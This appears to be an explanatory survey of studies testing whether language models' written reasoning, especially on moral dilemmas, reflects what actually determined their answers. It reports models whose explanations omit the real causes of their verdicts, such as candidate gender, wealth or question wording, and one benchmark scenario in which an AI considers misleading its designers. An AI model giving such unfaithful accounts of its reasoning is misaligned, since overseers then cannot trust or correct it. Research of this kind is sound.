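On easy moral questions, small models almost always give the same answer when a researcher deletes their reasoning. On harder dilemmas, replacing a model's reasoning with an argument for the other side usually changes the verdict. Neither result shows whether the reasoning includes the factors that the verdict depended on.

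Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and asks a model whether to give it to Ann, who is more likely to survive, or Ben, who has waited longer. When the prompt names Ben first, the model writes that waiting time is the fairest rule and chooses Ben. When the prompt names Ann first, it writes that survival matters most and chooses Ann. A researcher then keeps the prompt that names Ben first but replaces the argument about waiting with the one about survival, and the model chooses Ann. In this invented case, the written reasoning determines the verdict, but the order of the names determines the reasoning, and a reader would not learn that from the reasoning itself.

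In a trolley problem, a model might decide to pull the lever because five is more than one, and only then write down that reason. The text would be a post-hoc justification, but an accurate one. Written reasoning is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning that changes the answer can be unfaithful. A researcher therefore has to test separately whether the text changes the verdict and whether it accurately gives the reason for it.

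### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, covering subjects such as algebra, logic and school science. None was a set of moral dilemmas. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences. They then asked the model for its answer with none of the chain, with the first sentence, with the first two, and so on up to the full chain. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the chain probably made no difference to the answer.

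The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

The researchers also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue. One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and changed its answer to 4.67%. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order as cutting the reasoning short did.

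Both tests can mislead. If the answer stays the same after researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake later. An unchanged answer after part of the reasoning is cut also doesn't prove that the missing text played no role. A person who guesses a total and then adds up the figures can get the same number twice, but would have reported a different total if the sum had come out differently.

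That second problem affects any comparison of verdicts with and without reasoning. Madur's comparison, in which thinking changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts, is much like cutting off the reasoning before its first sentence. It suggests that most of those moral verdicts did not need the reasoning, but it leaves open whether the reasoning could have changed them.

Lanham and colleagues also found little relation between how much the reasoning improved accuracy and how much the answers depended on it. On one set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. The figures come from a single model from 2023, but later researchers have kept using the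 method.

Researchers could also cut the reasoning immediately before and after each recheck that van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted, and ask for the verdict each time, to see whether rechecking changes it.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model. At every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five small chat models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Three were about anachronisms, logic and sport. The fourth came from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social judgments, and asked whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate.

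For each model and task, they took 500 training examples and averaged the activations separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and no. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

**w** = (average activations before a yes) − (average activations before a no).

For a new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in this direction and used the result to predict the answer. They report accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

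They also took 50 correct answers per model and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 edit it minimally so that it implied the opposite answer. On the social questions, the results were:

| Model | Prediction before reasoning (AUC) | Answers changed after removing reasoning | Answers changed after reversing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.996 | 2% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
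| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.993 | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.998 | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.998 | 0% | 14% |

The models evidently did not need their reasoning to answer these questions, but opposing reasoning could still change some of the answers. On the logic questions, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88, which is consistent with reasoning having improved accuracy there in most models.

The social questions are much easier than the dilemmas in most of the studies covered so far. Another example is whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate. A direction that tracks how bad an action sounds would predict nearly every answer without representing a decision. Cox and colleagues accept a version of this point, suggesting that their method finds general concepts, such as plausibility, from which the answer follows. The early activations might predict the verdict less well in a close dilemma, where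 opposing considerations both apply.

To test whether the activations cause the answer rather than only predict it, the researchers added a multiple of **w** to them while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in a random direction. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally judged "telling on people" inappropriate. After a push towards yes, it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally commendable. The push changed the reasons along with the answer, and a reader could not have detected it from the text.

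Many of the altered answers were less coherent than this one. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the reasoning contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 altered responses across the four tasks, it found both faults in 108. Another 47 had a false premise that supported the conclusion, and 40 had true premises from which the conclusion did not follow. The researchers repeated the classification, and 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. They also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have changed some answers by acting directly on their words.

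These results may not apply to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS-20B, early activations predicted the answer less well on every task except anachronisms, and altering them changed hardly any answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model determines its answer largely during the chain of thought. But they tested only one such model, and their method of altering activations may not work on it.

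Recording a model's internal activity gives weaker evidence than changing it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* examines 54 moral prompts and finds that neurons with ethics-related descriptions rank higher in trolley cases than in other moral questions. The study explicitly leaves open whether those neurons influence the verdict.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

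A researcher can detect some unfaithful reasoning without editing the text or looking inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,834 pairs of non-moral factual questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" In each pair, the correct answer to one question is yes and to the other is no.

In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one example, its reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When the researchers reversed the question, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 responses. This time its reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument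 sounds reasonable alone, but the model used a different standard for each question and reached the same answer.

The researchers sampled ten responses to each question from 15 leading models. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model showed a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question, and its answers to the question it got wrong more often matched that bias. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs (about 650), compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1.

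Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% (two pairs) with a small thinking budget. Reasoning seems to have made its answers more consistent, but refusals explain part of the improvement. With the small budget, the model declined to answer some questions for lack of information. With the largest budget, it answered some of the same questions with invented reasons, and its rate rose slightly.

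Arcuschin and colleagues favour the explanation that the form of the question biases the model and the reasoning then justifies the biased answer. They found traces of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that different wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. In that case the reasoning would produce the answer, as it does in the ventilator example, but it still wouldn't reveal the influence of the wording.

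When applied to moral questions, this test reveals a contradiction only if the researcher holds the model to a principle that requires opposite answers. A model can consistently answer no to both of Lee and colleagues' questions about the injured deer. But if it says that neither of two places is south of the other, it must be wrong about one of them unless they share a latitude.

### Changing one concept in the question

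Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, directly test whether a model's explanations include the causes of its answer. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited her skills and the candidates' ages. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

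Their method turns this comparison into a score. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under test then gives 50 responses to each version, each with a chain of thought. For every concept *C*, the researchers estimate two quantities:

effect on answers, CE(*C*) = the average divergence between the answers to the altered questions and the answers to the original

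effect implied by explanations, EE(*C*) = the share of explanations that present *C* as an influence.

The divergence is zero if the answer probabilities stay the same, and it grows the more they change. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that change the answer and leave out those that don't.

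One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this is undetermined. The results for two models were:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect on answers | GPT-3.5: share of explanations | GPT-4o: effect on answers | GPT-4o: share of explanations |
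|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his action was just as ambiguous. They attribute the original "undetermined" answers partly to safety training, which the explanations never mentioned. GPT-4o's faithfulness score on this question was −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though wealth strongly affected its answers and almost never appeared in its explanations, so a high score does not rule out a serious omission.

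On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. The intervals are too wide to rank the models with confidence. The interval for GPT-3.5 on the stereotype questions runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The stereotype questions raise issues of fairness, but neither set consists of moral dilemmas. The method also relies on GPT-4o to change one concept at a time, and the researchers report that it sometimes made errors.

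A moral test could include, as one of its concepts, the story about hairspray that shifted Qwen3-4B's verdicts on Reddit disputes. Researchers could then compare the story's effect on the verdict with how often the reasoning mentions it, to measure how much the reasoning omits the story's influence.

Readers are unlikely to notice such gaps without help. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read chains of moral reasoning detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented content. Their trust in the reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they found an error.

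### Does a uniform style mean that reasoning is absent?

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* approaches the question through the style of the explanations. It uses Kohlberg's scale, which sorts moral reasons into six stages at three levels. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that he can't afford to save his dying wife. Reasons at each level might be:

| Stages | What the reasons appeal to | Example |
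|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Punishment and self-interest | Heinz should not steal, because he could go to prison. |
| 3 and 4 | Other people's expectations and social rules | Heinz should not steal, because society depends on people obeying the law. |
| 5 and 6 | Abstract principles and universal ethics | Heinz should steal, because the right to life outweighs the right to property. |

The stage depends on the kind of reason, so opposite verdicts can have the same stage. Thirteen models responded to six dilemmas under three prompts, and other language models assigned the stages. The average for each dilemma was:

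| Dilemma | Average stage |
|---|---|
| Trolley problem | 5.61 |
| Heinz | 5.54 |
| Lifeboat | 5.47 |
| Breaking a promise | 5.40 |
| Doctor deciding whether to tell the truth | 5.32 |
| Stolen food | 5.28 |

These six figures average 5.4, but the published share of responses at each stage implies an average of about 5.1, so the results are not entirely consistent. The study concludes that models do not adapt their reasoning to the problem and proposes that training has taught them the language of mature moral judgment without the reasoning behind it.

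The narrow range of stages is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model's explanations can stay at the same stage whether it reasons about the case or gives a fixed answer. Suppose a model permits pulling a lever that kills one worker to save five, citing the principle that fewer people should die. When a researcher reverses the numbers, it cites the same principle and answers no. Both explanations have the same stage, although the model responded correctly to the change. A model that appealed to human dignity and answered yes both times could also get the same stage twice.

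The scale also groups together arguments that appeal to very different abstract principles and can lead to opposite verdicts, such as the argument that nobody may use an innocent person as a means and the argument that everyone's life counts equally. The scoring may also favour uniformity, because developers train chatbots to use the kind of language that Kohlberg's highest stages describe. The study acknowledges this possible circularity and recommends checking the stages against human ratings.

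Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average stage from 5.20 to 5.48. The difference between the three prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but this increase is almost as large as the whole range between dilemmas. It could mean that reasoning makes explanations sound slightly more principled, but it does not show whether the verdicts changed.

The study's better evidence concerns mismatches between reasons and choices. Reasons and choices generally agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mismatches were largest in models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. But counting a mismatch requires assigning the choice its own stage on Kohlberg's scale, which classifies reasons. Refusing to steal the drug, for example, could reflect fear of prison or a universal principle about property.

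More detailed scoring can reveal differences that Kohlberg's stages don't capture. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts, mostly in moral philosophy, wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI system considers misleading its designers so that it can help more people in crisis. One criterion is whether the reasoning addresses the system's obligations to those people. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote at length about honesty towards the designers but failed that criterion, although its explanation would probably be rated at a high stage. Among models whose full reasoning is public, average scores ranged from 50.8 to 70.3 out of 100.

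*MoReBench* scored the models' final responses as well as their reasoning. DeepSeek R1 scored 64.5 for its reasoning and 72.9 for its final response, which was almost twice as long. GPT-OSS-120B scored 50.8 for its reasoning and 69.9 for its final response, which was nearly five times as long. Some of the considerations in the final responses may therefore have been added for the reader, and others may be practical advice, which the criteria also reward.

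### Exchanging reasoning between twin dilemmas

A direct test for moral cases would swap the reasoning between two versions of a dilemma that differ in one relevant feature. The researcher would collect a model's reasoning for each version, then give the model the facts of one version with the reasoning written for the other and ask for a verdict immediately.

In the original lever case, five workers are on the main track and one is on the siding. In the twin, the numbers are reversed. The reasoning for the original supports pulling the lever, while the facts of the twin oppose it. If the model answers yes, its verdict followed the reasoning, and if it answers no, the verdict followed the facts. These are invented rates of yes answers for all four combinations:

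| Facts in the prompt | Reasoning from the original | Reasoning from the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original: five on the main track | 95% | 30% |
| Twin: five on the siding | 70% | 5% |

Swapping the reasoning while keeping the facts fixed changes the rate by 65 points, and swapping the facts while keeping the reasoning fixed changes it by 25 points. These add up to the 90-point difference between the two ordinary cases, 95% and 5%. In this example, most of the facts' influence on the verdict passes through the written reasoning, and the rest is direct.

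The researcher should remove any sentence that states the verdict, since the model could copy it. The reasoning will also contain a false statement about the new case, such as the wrong number of workers on the main track. A model that answers no may have noticed the error, which would be sensible and wouldn't show that it ignores reasoning in general. To avoid this, the researcher could transfer only the principle, for instance that fewer people should die. A model that applies the principle to the facts should then answer yes in the original and no in the twin.

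A limited search found no published study that swaps a model's reasoning between twin moral dilemmas. The closest test, in an appendix to *MoReBench*, keeps the facts the same and replaces the model's reasoning with an expert's argument of about 500 words. It covers 30 dilemmas, each with two possible actions and expert-written arguments for both.

Depending on the model, the original choice changed in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases when the expert's argument opposed it and in 1.3% to 9.6% when the argument supported it. Replacing the text therefore had little effect unless the new text argued for the other action. The paper is inconsistent about one of the three models, which is named as an open Qwen model in the body text and as GPT-5-mini in the results table.

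*MoReBench* takes these results as a sign that chains of thought are probably faithful in such cases. The results show that the verdict can depend heavily on the text, but not that what influenced the verdict appears in the model's own reasoning. An expert's argument may also state its conclusion, and the model might follow only that conclusion.

Opposing text changed far more verdicts here than on Cox and colleagues' social questions, where it changed 10% to 38%. The dilemmas here were harder, the models were larger and trained to reason, and the replacement text was a full argument instead of a minimal edit. Any of these could explain the gap.

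Researchers could use pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant feature to test both whether the written reasoning influences the verdict and whether it omits something that did. Suppose a model usually permits pulling the lever in a trolley problem in dry weather and usually forbids it in the rain, but its reasoning never mentions the weather. The researcher gives the model the dry case with reasoning from the rainy one. If the model now usually forbids pulling the lever, the rain influenced the verdict through reasoning that did not mention it. If the model still usually permits it, the rain probably affected the verdict directly. The researcher would need many chains of thought from each version, because verdicts can vary even when the case stays the same.
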